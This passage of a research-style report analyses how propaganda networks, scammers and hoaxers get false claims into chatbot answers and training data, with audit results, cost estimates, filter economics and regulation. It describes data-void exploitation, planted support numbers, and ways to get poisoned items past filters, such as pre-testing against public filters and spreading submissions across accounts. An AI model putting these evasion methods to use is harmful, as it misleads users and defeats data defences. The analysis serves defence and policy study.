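Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard counted answers in which the chatbot flagged a claim as disinformation, but that can explain only part of the gap. BHRRC, a business and human rights organisation, gives the breakdown of an earlier NewsGuard audit, which covered stories from a different Russian network. Of 570 answers, 152 stated the falsehood outright and 29 repeated it with a disclaimer. NewsGuard counted both, giving a rate of 31.75%. Without the answers that carried disclaimers, it would have been 26.7%. If the proportions were similar in March 2025, excluding those answers would cut 33.55% to about 28%, still more than five times 5%.

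The wording of the questions probably matters more. NewsGuard asked, for example, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which falsely assumes that the Ukrainian president banned Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and told the chatbot to begin with yes or no. A chatbot has to contradict NewsGuard's question to avoid the falsehood, whereas the yes-or-no question prompts it to check the claim.

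The choice of chatbots and the timing may also have contributed. Six of NewsGuard's ten chatbots weren't in the later study. By late April, NewsGuard's findings had been in the news for weeks, so a chatbot that searched for one of its stories could find articles calling the story false. The three broad questions made little difference, because even if all 21 false answers came from the other ten questions, the rate for those would be 6.6%.

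Both teams started from false stories and asked about them, which few users do, so neither figure estimates how often ordinary users see Russian falsehoods.

### What the data void explains

The idea of a data void comes from research on search engines. If no reliable outlet has covered a claim, most of the pages a chatbot finds about it are likely to come from the people making the claim.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that this accounts for the Pravda citations. If grooming had worked, they would expect the sites to come up in answers to all kinds of questions. Pravda sites never came up in answers to the broad questions, but they came up 14 times in answers to the five NewsGuard questions and 20 times in answers to the five narrow ones.

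Most of the citations also came from Copilot. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited Pravda and Grok did so six times, which leaves 28 citations for Copilot. None of these came from broad questions, so Copilot cited Pravda in 35% of its answers to the other ten questions. An attacker's exposure rate therefore depends heavily on which chatbot people use. Similarly, Gemini's research agent cited far more user-generated pages than OpenAI's.

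Being cited also led to support for the planted claim less often than in the product experiments. Only four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda (12%) used it to support the claim, while about half of Co-STORM's exposed reports named the invented product. But only one of the other 30 answers explicitly called a Pravda site a source of disinformation, and about ten presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

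The data void explains the citations better than it explains the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never cited Pravda. It may have retrieved the sites without citing them, learned the claims in training, as models apparently did with Chinese state media, or guessed. Alyukov and colleagues found that Gemini's repeated answers to the same question disagreed 17% of the time, compared with 3–4% for the other chatbots. That inconsistency suggests guessing more than a firmly learned falsehood. The researchers say they can't fully rule out that the models made up the false claims.

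They also think that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda translates everything. This breadth is weak evidence about intent, because when an article costs a fraction of a cent, choosing subjects may cost more than translating everything, including some articles that happen to fill data voids.

### What later audits add

Four later audits tested different mixtures of chatbots, languages and questions:

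- Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages.
- The British think tank Demos studied claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an outlet under EU sanctions that the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports the results.
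- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover.
- Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews.

| Audit | Answers | What counted | Share of answers |
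|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | About 450 | Repeated a false story | 33.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| ISD | 300 | Cited a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| Demos | 3,000 | Supported or amplified the outlet's claim | About 17% |
| GDI | 256 | Repeated a false or contested claim | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 | Cited a source owned or influenced by a hostile state | 34.6% (Russian), 9.8% (English), 4.0% (Latvian) |

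GDI's rates are high partly because it tested only data voids and counted a claim as repeated even when the chatbot attributed and doubted it. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, but Mistral did so in only 20%. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%. Those last two figures are close to NewsGuard's, although the models GDI tested are more than a year newer.

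One GDI question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russian state media said it had, but GDI says it never happened. Across eight answers, Mistral variously rejected the claim, reported it with a warning, reported it without one, and stated it as fact. Someone who checked only once could have concluded that Mistral was either reliable or completely unreliable.

ISD's results suggest that the wording of questions helps explain the gap between the first two audits. Chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. These figures measure how often chatbots cited such sources, not how often their answers were false.

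The Pravda network rarely appears in these later results. ISD found two links to it in 300 answers, and it supplied 1% of the hostile-state citations in the Latvian study. Most of those citations came from openly Russian sources such as state media and government institutions. The EU blocked two of the main outlets, RT and Sputnik, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But most chatbots still give users access to content from sanctioned outlets, according to a Reporters Without Borders investigation described in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Russia gets these citations at little or no extra cost, as it does with state media text in training data.

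The Latvian study is also a problem for the data-void explanation, because hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. Language made the biggest difference, with answers in Russian citing these sources more than eight times as often as answers in Latvian. In a comparison with Sweden's 2026 election, the rate in Russian was 20.9%. State outlets are among the biggest publishers in Russian, so a search in that language may rank them highly even when there is plenty of other coverage. ISD found little difference between languages, but it didn't test Russian.

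Citations of these sources didn't increase before the Latvian election, which suggests that they resulted from the assistants' usual way of choosing sources rather than a coordinated campaign. The answers were generally factual. Their main fault was that the assistants seldom identified state-owned sources as such.

GDI ran a small test of whether hostile sites cause the false answers by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. The number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 out of 34 to one. The number that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a real effect, but Claude may have found the same claims on other sites. If so, finding a hostile source in an answer doesn't prove the answer would have been different without it.

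### A data void that lasts a day

A data void can last only a few hours. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos. More than 850,000 people watched it in a day before X suspended the account that posted it.

The next morning, Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview repeated the accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The sources cited in the AI Overview didn't mention the accusation.

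Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's article, says the group may have benefited from chatbots by accident. Lawfare similarly distinguishes Storm-1516's stories, which spread so widely that they end up in search results, from Pravda's deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. Whether the group meant to influence chatbots makes little difference to its costs. It needed a video to fool human viewers anyway, and the chatbots repeated the accusation at no extra cost. The group also had no upkeep costs, because the accusation would lose most of its value after election day.

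### Fake support lines

Fraud has a clearer financial return than propaganda. In September 2026, the Israeli security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz described a campaign they call Dark Sourcery, in which scammers post fake customer support numbers around the web, including on social networks and on government and university websites. Someone who asks a chatbot how to change a flight may get the scammers' number instead of the airline's.

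The person who answers offers to make the change, but asks for bank card details or charges far more than the real price, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026). The researchers have found active attacks on 374 brands, mainly airlines, travel platforms and banks. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that thousands of new posts appear every day. AI systems can keep finding a phone number in archived copies after a website has deleted the original post, so scammers don't have to replace every post that is removed.

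Some evidence suggests that the scammers have AI systems in mind. Globes says they use generative engine optimization and disguise the numbers so that they get past filters but AI systems can still read them. But NEWSru.co.il describes the pages as optimized for search engines as well as AI, and Gizmodo points out that con artists have planted fake support numbers in Google Search for years. A scammer who already writes such pages can reach chatbots at almost no extra cost.

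The count of 374 brands measures attacks, not how often they work. Neither news report gives the rate at which chatbots give out the planted numbers. OpenAI closed the researchers' report because its models' answers vary and it couldn't reproduce the results reliably. That is a poor reason to dismiss the problem. If a chatbot gives out a scammer's number in one answer out of 100, most attempts to reproduce it will fail, but about 10,000 of every million people who ask will still receive it.

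### Scams that reach chatbots by accident

AI models sometimes give wrong phone numbers that no attacker planted. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* tested seven models with 178 questions about named brands. A wrong number might be out of date, belong to another department or not exist, so the 36% error rate is mainly useful as a warning against blaming attackers for every error. To show that a campaign worked, researchers need to match the number in the answer to one in a planted post. This is easy with phone numbers because a particular number, like the invented product names in the experiments, is unlikely to appear in an answer by chance.

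Chatbots can also help scammers who have planted no content for them to find. Willison (2024) describes a man who found a suspicious Facebook support number through Google and asked Meta's chatbot whether it was genuine. The chatbot made up an answer, saying that the number was genuine and that Meta listed it as a contact. The number belonged to a scammer who had targeted only people using a search engine.

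Much of this evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Aurascape, whose report on planted support numbers Gizmodo describes, sells AI security. Seer is a marketing agency that helps brands with their AI visibility. Lasker says his team is working to close the gap that the scammers exploit, which suggests a commercial interest too. Such companies have little reason to publish a test in which the scams failed, though their examples may well be real.

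### The rabies hoax

Protesters want AI systems to be wrong, and they often say so openly. A Reddit group devoted to data poisoning started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Members write false stories that look like ordinary posts, hoping AI companies will collect them.

In June, they posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies after the vice president bit him. For a while, people who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether the president was dead got an AI summary stating that he had died of rabies on 7 June. The posts were obviously a joke, and one gave the vice president's age as 205, but the summary repeated the claim without the absurd details that would have made readers suspicious.

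The cause is clearer here than in most of the propaganda audits. No real event could have produced a report that Trump died of rabies on that date, so the claim almost certainly came from the posts, directly or through copies. DuckDuckGo's summary seems to have since been corrected, and AdNews doesn't report how many people saw the false version.

The group also faces little risk of punishment. Its members don't hide what they are doing, unlike the supplement promoters who led another subreddit to change its rules. Reddit says it hasn't acted against the group because the posts are clearly satire, so they wouldn't generally count as misleading under its rules. Those rules protect human readers who recognize the satire, but an AI system may not recognize it.

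Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, compares the group's work to what brands do when they try to influence AI answers. He thinks a small amount of material can be enough. The rabies hoax supports this for answers based on a search, but it isn't evidence that the group has damaged any model's training, which is a separate and harder aim.

The group is large enough, in principle, for a training attack. If every follower posted once and 4% of the posts got through a developer's filters, as in the simulation of planted comments, 1,840 posts would reach the training data, more than seven times the 250 documents that planted a backdoor. But those 250 documents all taught the model the same response to the same trigger, which thousands of unrelated jokes would not do. A joke about the president would also have to outweigh an enormous amount of accurate text about him.

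### What each appearance costs

No campaign's budget and number of appearances are both known, so any comparison needs assumptions. Suppose the Pravda network costs $100,000 a year including staff, and people ask chatbots 10 million questions a year about the war. ISD found two Pravda links in 300 answers, so Pravda would appear in at most 0.67% of answers, or about 67,000. At that rate, each appearance would cost $1.50. If only 12% of those answers used Pravda to support its claim, as in the study by Alyukov and colleagues, each supporting answer would cost about $13.

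Suppose the scammers in Dark Sourcery make 3,000 posts a day at 20 cents each, the price of a Reddit comment from an aged account. That is $600 a day, or $1.60 for each of the 374 brands. If 1,000 people a day ask a chatbot for a brand's phone number and 1% get the scammers' number, each appearance of that number costs the scammers 16 cents.

The rabies hoax probably cost no money. If members wrote 100 posts at five minutes each, the work took just over eight hours, worth $167 at $20 an hour. If 1,000 people saw the false summary, that is about 17 cents' worth of time per person.

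| Campaign | Assumed cost | Assumed appearances | Cost per appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda, one year | $100,000 | 67,000 | $1.50 |
| Fake support number, one brand for one day | $1.60 | 10 | $0.16 |
| Rabies hoax | $167 of unpaid time | 1,000 | $0.17 |

A tenfold change in the assumptions would be easy to justify and could reverse the order. The estimate for Pravda is also unfair to the network, because it assigns the whole budget to influencing chatbots and leaves out human readers.

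The fraud estimate is more useful for judging profit because fraud, unlike propaganda and protest, has a clear break-even point. One caller overcharged by $100 covers the cost of targeting that brand for two months, during which the scammer's number would appear about 600 times. The scam therefore breaks even if one in 600 people who see the number loses $100, which seems easy to achieve because these people already want to call the company.

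### Volume and competition

Little-known sites succeed more because they lack competition than because they publish a lot. Pravda publishes millions of articles a year but never came up in answers to the three broad questions that Alyukov and colleagues asked. Germain got his claim into several AI systems with a single page on a subject nobody else had written about.

The void can concern a single claim, even when its subject is widely covered. News about the president of the United States is abundant, but newspapers don't ordinarily report that he hasn't died of rabies. There was also plenty of reporting on the war in Ukraine, but hardly any on a capture of Volnoye that didn't happen. An invented claim often has no competition at first because nobody has had a reason to deny it. The void closes once journalists respond, which they usually do for a president but may never do for a small village.

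Established publishers are an exception, because a site's standing, which takes years to build, can make up for competition from other sources. In the Latvian study, Russian state media appeared mostly on well-documented subjects. That fits the live tests in which pages on an established website did about twice as well as pages on new ones.

Publishing many posts can still be useful. The Dark Sourcery scammers have to replace posts that websites delete, and Lasker says people trust a number more when several sources seem to confirm it. Models may react the same way, since adding apparently independent sources raised the success rate in experiments, while repeating one source hardly did.

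For propagandists, volume is also a cheap way to find data voids. Suppose one article in 10,000 falls into a void that somebody later asks about. At a quarter of a cent each, 10,000 articles cost $25. Guerra and colleagues spent about $19 per claim when they chose their data voids by hand, so bulk publishing costs about as much as careful targeting for a publisher who doesn't mind which falsehood succeeds. It doesn't suit a scammer who wants to impersonate a particular airline, because the scammer can't leave the subject to chance.

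## What defence costs, and who pays

The scammers behind the fake support numbers have to keep posting because websites delete their posts. How much that hurts them depends on what each post costs. If a filter or moderator removes a share p of planted items, an attacker must submit 1/(1−p) items for each one that survives. To get the 250 documents that planted a backdoor past the filter, an attacker would have to submit 2,500 if it removes 90% and 25,000 if it removes 99%. Raising the removal rate from 90% to 99% increases the attacker's cost tenfold because the filter misses a tenth as many items, while raising it from zero to 50% only doubles the cost.

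The table applies this to 250 surviving items at prices from earlier sections.

| Item | Price each | No filter | 90% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written web page | $0.0025 | $0.63 | $6.25 | $62.50 |
| Comment from an aged Reddit account | $0.20 | $50 | $500 | $5,000 |
| Paid article on a Chinese website | $7.25 | $1,813 | $18,125 | $181,250 |
| Post from an established Reddit account | $15 | $3,750 | $37,500 | $375,000 |

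A 99% filter adds about $60 to the cost of the web pages, too little to deter anyone, and more than $370,000 to the cost of the posts from established accounts. The added cost for Chinese articles falls between these figures, though National Business Daily's *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么？* (2026) reports that the cheapest articles cost less than 20 yuan.

An attacker who wants a chatbot to fetch a page may need only one comment or post to get past the filter. If the filter removes 99% of them, the attacker would spend an average of $20 to get one comment through from an aged account, or $1,500 to get one post through from an established account. The attack in the worked example earned about $1,530, so the comment would use up hardly any of that gain and the post would use up nearly all of it.

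### Where the multiplier breaks down

The formula gives the average number of submissions an attacker needs, but a small attack may need many more. If a filter has a 90% chance of removing each comment, an attacker who submits ten still has a 35% chance of losing them all, and needs to submit 29 to be 95% sure that at least one survives. Chance matters less in a large attack. To be 95% sure of getting 250 documents past the same filter, an attacker needs to submit about 2,760, only 10% more than the average of 2,500.

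These figures assume that the filter treats each item independently, but in practice items from one campaign resemble each other. Suppose the filter has a 90% chance of recognising the template behind a batch, and removes every copy if it does. The attack then has a 10% chance of success whether the attacker submits 250 items or 25,000, and only a new template improves the odds. Resemblance can also help the attacker. Graf and colleagues could run their comments through the filters for Dolma 3, and so could anyone planning an attack. An attacker who submits only text that has passed a public filter loses almost no items to that filter.

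Submitting in bulk may also expose the attacker. Suppose each submission has a 0.1% chance of alerting someone who then deletes the whole campaign. An attacker who submits 250 items has a 78% chance of escaping notice. With 2,500 items the chance is 8%, and with 25,000 it is practically zero. A filter that seems to add only an affordable expense can therefore defeat an attack by forcing the attacker to submit enough items to be noticed. Spreading the items over many accounts reduces the risk, but the attacker then has to buy the accounts.

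Search companies look for content produced in bulk. Google prohibits generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, and its examples of prohibited conduct include setting up several sites to hide the scale. *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) describes reports that Google's summer spam update focused on mass-generated AI content.

Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, told Beijing Youth Daily that a single planted article can look like ordinary promotion. Its purpose becomes clear only when someone examines the whole batch together. A search engine or an AI company sees enough sites to do that, but a forum moderator sees only one part of the campaign.

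### What the defender loses

An attacker pays only for attacks, but a defender pays to check everything, including data and models that nobody has touched. Defence can also reduce accuracy, and *TARE* measures this loss for backdoor removal in small image models. The usual test compares a poisoned model's accuracy before and after the repair. *TARE* also applies the repair to a twin model trained the same way but with almost no poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor. Any accuracy the twin loses is a loss the developer would incur even without an attack.

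Seven of the eight defences lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth usually ruined the model. The loss depended partly on how much trustworthy data the defender had. One method, which removes parts of the network and then retrains it, lowered accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. Another method repairs a model only if a detector finds a backdoor, so a model correctly judged clean loses no accuracy. Forcing that repair on a clean model lowered its accuracy by 3.40 points.

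Published figures can hide these losses. For three of the 16 attacks in a standard benchmark, the training settings left the poisoned models undertrained. Some repairs include further training, which made those models more accurate, so the defence appeared to improve accuracy rather than reduce it. These results show why a defence needs testing on clean models too, though they don't establish what it would cost to protect a large language model.

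For text, the main danger of filtering is discarding legitimate sources. A corpus of 20 trillion tokens contains about 40 billion documents of 500 tokens each. A filter that wrongly removes 1% of them would discard 400 million legitimate documents to catch some of the 250 planted ones. The loss might not matter to the developer if those documents were dull or repetitive, but it would be serious if they included most of the text in a small language.

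Retrieval has the same problem. If one recommendation in 100 is fake, Luo and Chen's filter for unfamiliar brands would discard about 71 genuine recommendations for each fake it caught.

### Which cost each defence raises

Filtering reduces the share of items that survive. Other defences act on different parts of the attacker's calculation.

| Defence | Effect on the attacker | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
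| Source weighting | Cheap sites bring less exposure | Trusted sites may sell space |
| Agreement between independent sources | More items needed | Copies can look independent |
| Delay before new pages count | Gain starts later | Also delays news and corrections |
| Account costs | Each item costs more | Honest newcomers pay too |
| Labels on weak evidence | Fewer readers act | Readers may ignore them |
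| Provenance records | Penalty more likely | Somebody must keep and check them |
| Penalties | Larger loss if caught | Throwaway accounts have little to lose |

Source weighting means giving some sites more influence over the answer. According to Zhang Dezhi of the China Advertising Association, DeepSeek sorts sources into tiers. Its top tier includes government sites, reports from authoritative institutions, central state media and brands' registered official websites. It uses news-licensed local and trade media to help verify claims, and treats unlicensed accounts as high-risk.

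Ranking sources in tiers should make manipulation more expensive. An employee of a GEO firm told Beijing Youth Daily that the firm uses paid news sites because models give them more weight, and self-published accounts because they are cheaper and accept articles that news sites reject. If the cheap accounts stop working, GEO firms will have to pay the news sites. But that would also make the space those sites sell more valuable, which may tempt them to sell more of it. Putting brands' own websites in the top tier also does little to stop companies from exaggerating about themselves.

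Some Chinese media and industry figures want an official list of trusted sources. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Song Xiangqing, vice-president of a Chinese trade association, proposed one in March. News organisations would benefit commercially, and one media executive told Beijing Youth Daily that the scandal was good news for the press. China Media Project warns that concern about real harm to consumers can help legitimise state control over what counts as true. If the list favoured state media, sellers would have to pay more for influence, and the government would gain influence without paying for it.

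Search engines also weight sources less formally. Google generally assumes a new page is as good as the rest of its domain. This saves Google from judging each page from scratch, but it also makes a page on a respected site worth buying, as the live tests suggested.

A system can also give less weight to one kind of page. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Ray, a search marketer, found a 38% drop in how often Google's AI Overviews cite lists in which a company ranks itself first. A company would now need about 1.6 times as many pages to get the original number of citations. Ray also found that 83% of AI answers that used such a page left the company out. That may matter more, because a citation without a mention brings the company few customers.

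Requiring agreement between sources raises the number of items an attacker needs, but only if the sources are independent. Lian warns of "synthetic consensus", in which AI systems retrieve and repeat copies of one claim until it appears to have many sources. For medical, financial and other high-stakes questions, he recommends that systems never give a firm answer based on one source, and that people review some answers.

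A delay works best against falsehoods that lose their value quickly. If chatbots had ignored all new pages for a week, they could not have used new posts about the fake Talarico video the next morning, but they would also have missed the articles debunking it. A mattress seller running a 13-week campaign would lose only about 8% of the gain to a week's delay. Delaying the release of Wikipedia snapshots is easier to justify because people don't rely on training data for today's news.

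Labels that flag weak evidence leave the planted claim in the answer but reduce the share of readers who act on it. Cutting that share by 90% would reduce the manipulator's gain as much as cutting exposure by 90%, but it is unclear how close a real label would come to that.

### Who does the cleaning

Volunteers remove bad edits from Wikipedia and moderate most of Reddit's forums, but AI companies profit from the cleaned-up text. Readers bear the cost of what the volunteers miss. If a chatbot gives a traveller a scammer's phone number and the traveller loses money on the call, the chatbot's company may lose nothing.

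Checking comments can cost far more than posting them. Suppose a volunteer moderator spends two minutes on each suspicious comment, and one in 20 turns out to be planted. Removing each planted comment then takes 40 minutes of volunteer time, worth about $13 at $20 an hour, while the attacker spent 20 cents on it. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured how much work planted content adds for moderators.

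AI search also changes how many people visit these sites. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, studied 105,012 Reddit forums between January 2024 and July 2025. Google's AI Overviews can cite Reddit's general forums but not those marked as adult, so the researchers compared the two groups before and after Google expanded the feature to six more countries. Daily comments in the general forums rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, and the number of people commenting by 12.4%. Small and medium-sized forums gained most.

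More comments are good for Reddit as a business, but they probably mean more work for moderators, especially in small forums. Some of the increase could be covert promotion, because sellers also have a reason to prefer forums that AI Overviews can cite. The study counted comments and commenters but did not assess whether they were sincere.

The gain may not last. Experience-based forums had benefited most, but they lost most of that advantage after Google introduced AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving the search page. Wikipedia seems to have lost readers already. Zhang, Cui and Zhang cite an estimate that AI Overviews cut its page views by about 15%. If fewer readers become editors, bad edits could stay up longer just as more people see them through AI systems.

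AI companies pay for some of this content, but their deals are with Reddit, not the volunteers who moderate its forums. Paying for content also doesn't reward careful moderation unless the amount depends on the content's quality.

The AI companies could do more of the checking. In the tests of deep-research agents, having a language model check user-generated text only modestly increased the number of model calls. The cost would then fall on the companies that earn money from the answers, and they can compare posts across forums.

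### Search rules and AI answers

Google's spam rules have explicitly covered its AI answers since May 2026, but PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that the update applied existing rules and added no new ones. Southern (2026), citing research from Cornell Tech, argues in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that the rules are hard to enforce at the source.

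Google can lower a site in its results or remove it. That is a serious threat to a company that depends on its own website, but a seller who plants comments on Reddit risks only a cheap account. Punishing the company that benefits from the comments would deter this more strongly, but rivals could then plant obvious spam in that company's name to get it punished.

Some of Google's rules apply to the host instead. One covers outside content that a site publishes mainly to take advantage of its own good ranking. Google gives press-release services and sites designed for public posts as examples of acceptable content, so the rule does little about two of the cheapest places to plant text. In the European Economic Area, Google doesn't apply manual penalties under this rule, but it may rank the outside content separately from the rest of the site.

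In October, Google expanded its advice to hosts on preventing spam by their users, and it now names tools that let people publish shared pages, generated content or web apps (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More*). Montti interprets the change as a sign of wider manual enforcement (2026, *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*). The threat of losing search traffic gives these hosts a reason to pay for moderation, but volunteers may still do much of the work.

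### China after the Apollo-9 broadcast

When CCTV showed chatbots recommending an invented wristband in March 2026, China had no specific rules for GEO. Cheng reports that, in response, ByteDance said its chatbot Doubao was unaffected, and Alibaba said the same of its Qwen model's core reasoning. Alibaba's reply didn't address the problem, because a model can reason normally from false search results. ByteDance's claim is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' live test, in which Doubao often repeated planted details.

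Existing laws covered much of the trade. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China* lists the advertising law, which requires advertisements to be truthful and identifiable, along with laws on unfair competition and consumer rights. It also notes that the same programme's exposé of digital advertising a decade ago led to several years of tighter enforcement.

China's internet regulator announced a four-month campaign against AI abuses on 30 April, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The campaign also covered data poisoning (MLex, *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks*, 2026). A second campaign, against false information about businesses, urged platforms to hire more staff and improve their technology, which puts more of the cost of cleaning up content on companies (MLex, 2026).

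By October, China also had voluntary standards for GEO. They cover manipulation, as well as sellers' visibility measurements, contracts and prices (Pentzek, 2026, *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*). The same month, DeepSeek opened its search service to other developers and said that it filters out GEO manipulation. The commentary *留给GEO的时间不多了* (2026) cautions that announcing a filter doesn't prove that it catches everything.

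### What prosecutors have to prove

AI answers vary from one attempt to the next, which makes evidence hard to collect. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi (2026), in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, argue that this need not prevent a false advertising case. If a seller publishes an invented ranking, the authorities don't have to show that a chatbot repeated it or that anyone believed it. They need more evidence to claim that the seller used technical means to disrupt the AI service. For such claims, Chen and Zhu recommend repeated tests over time, along with records of what the seller published and when.

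They therefore prioritise record-keeping by clients, GEO firms, platforms and AI companies, which would also help to divide responsibility. They think a client that ordered the false claims should usually bear the main liability, and that an AI company should be neither liable for everything it cites nor automatically exempt.

True but one-sided material is harder to deal with. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor, told Beijing Youth Daily that the test is whether the information is false. That test would permit a paid comparison in which every sentence is accurate. Chen and Zhu think that selective and repeated claims can also mislead, but they acknowledge that the law has not settled how to judge such claims.

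### Fines of 50,000 yuan

In two Chinese cases, the fine was 50,000 yuan ($7,250). IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026) reports that regulators in Shenzhen fined a small GEO firm that amount for false advertising. The firm had tested what AI models tend to cite, then posted invented industry scores on several social platforms. In June, regulators in Beijing's Chaoyang district had imposed the same fine on a firm that claimed a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate on its own website.

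China Media Project gives the price of a three-month GEO subscription as 3,600 to 32,800 yuan, so the fine equals about 14 of the cheapest contracts or fewer than two of the most expensive. A firm that sold one of the cheapest contracts to each of 200 clients a year would take in 720,000 yuan and, by the earlier estimate, have about 210,000 left after paying to write and place the articles. A fine would take nearly a quarter of the remainder.

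However, the firm also has to consider how likely a fine is. If China has 500 GEO firms and regulators fine two a year, each firm's expected penalty is 200 yuan, or one yuan per client. There may be less publicised cases, but even 50 fines a year would raise the expected penalty to only 25 yuan per client. At that rate, a firm has a one-in-ten chance of being fined, and the fine would have to reach 2.1 million yuan for the expected penalty to match the 210,000 yuan the firm has left. A smaller fine might be enough, because the firm also pays for staff and upkeep out of that sum.

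A flat fine also doesn't grow with the size of the campaign, but penalties under American law can. The Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule on fake reviews and testimonials allows penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation. If each planted comment counted as a violation and had a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to a $50,000 penalty, the expected cost would be $5 per comment, 25 times the price of buying one. In Britain, the competition regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaches that include fake reviews, so a large company can't treat the penalty as a minor marketing expense.

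Neither law deals specifically with AI answers, and it may be unclear whether a particular forum comment counts as a review or testimonial. Regulators also have to connect an anonymous account to whoever paid for it. Higher fines would do little to deter foreign propagandists or scammers who already risk prosecution for fraud, but they could deter a company with a known name and assets to lose.

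## The four routes compared as AI use grows

An attacker loses the same amount from a fine or a deleted post whether a thousand people see the planted answer or a million. Growth in AI use therefore tends to favour the attacker, but by a different amount on each route.

### How much information now passes through AI

About half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, and about a quarter used them daily, according to Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). More adults, six in ten, said they read AI search summaries, and another tenth weren't sure whether they did.

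Chatbot use varies by subject. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June survey in which 34% of American adults said they use chatbots for health and a quarter said they use them to diagnose symptoms. Almost all of these users (95%) find the information at least somewhat helpful. That figure measures satisfaction, and someone given a planted answer could be just as satisfied.

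News is a smaller use of chatbots. The share of people worldwide who use them for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, but only 1% call AI their main news source, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). A third of those who get news from chatbots ask them whether a news source is reliable, so people may check a planted claim with the same chatbot that repeated it.

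Estimates of how many people use AI for shopping vary widely. *More consumers using AI tools but still lots of mistrust* (Retail Customer Experience, 2026) reports a survey in which one in five American consumers had done so. In a survey published by Search Engine Land, more than three in four had done so in the previous six months. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) gives 54%. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in how the surveys defined shopping.

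Yet AI assistants account for less than 1% of visits to retailers' websites, according to an analysis that Wahba cites. That figure counts only people who click a link, and many shoppers may read a recommendation and then go to the shop some other way. According to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), AI services sent American retail sites 91% more visits on Cyber Monday 2026 than a year earlier, and those visits were 72% more likely than others to end in a purchase. The previous year they were only 17% more likely. The chatbots didn't necessarily persuade these visitors, who may already have decided to buy.

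### How often people open the sources

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 Americans during March 2025. Only about 1% of visits to a results page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source the overview cited. The researchers checked at most three sources per overview, so the true rate may be slightly higher. At 1%, about 100 of every 10,000 people shown a false claim would click through to its source.

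A randomised experiment in January and February 2026 found that this isn't only because Google shows overviews for questions that need no further reading (Agarwal and Sen, 2026, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*). A browser extension hid the overviews from some participants but not others. Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. In those searches, people who could see it opened 0.38 outside pages on average, compared with 0.61 for people who couldn't. That is a drop of 38%, which Agarwal and Sen's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* revises to 39.8%. Both groups were about equally satisfied with their searches, so people who read fewer pages apparently didn't feel they were missing anything.

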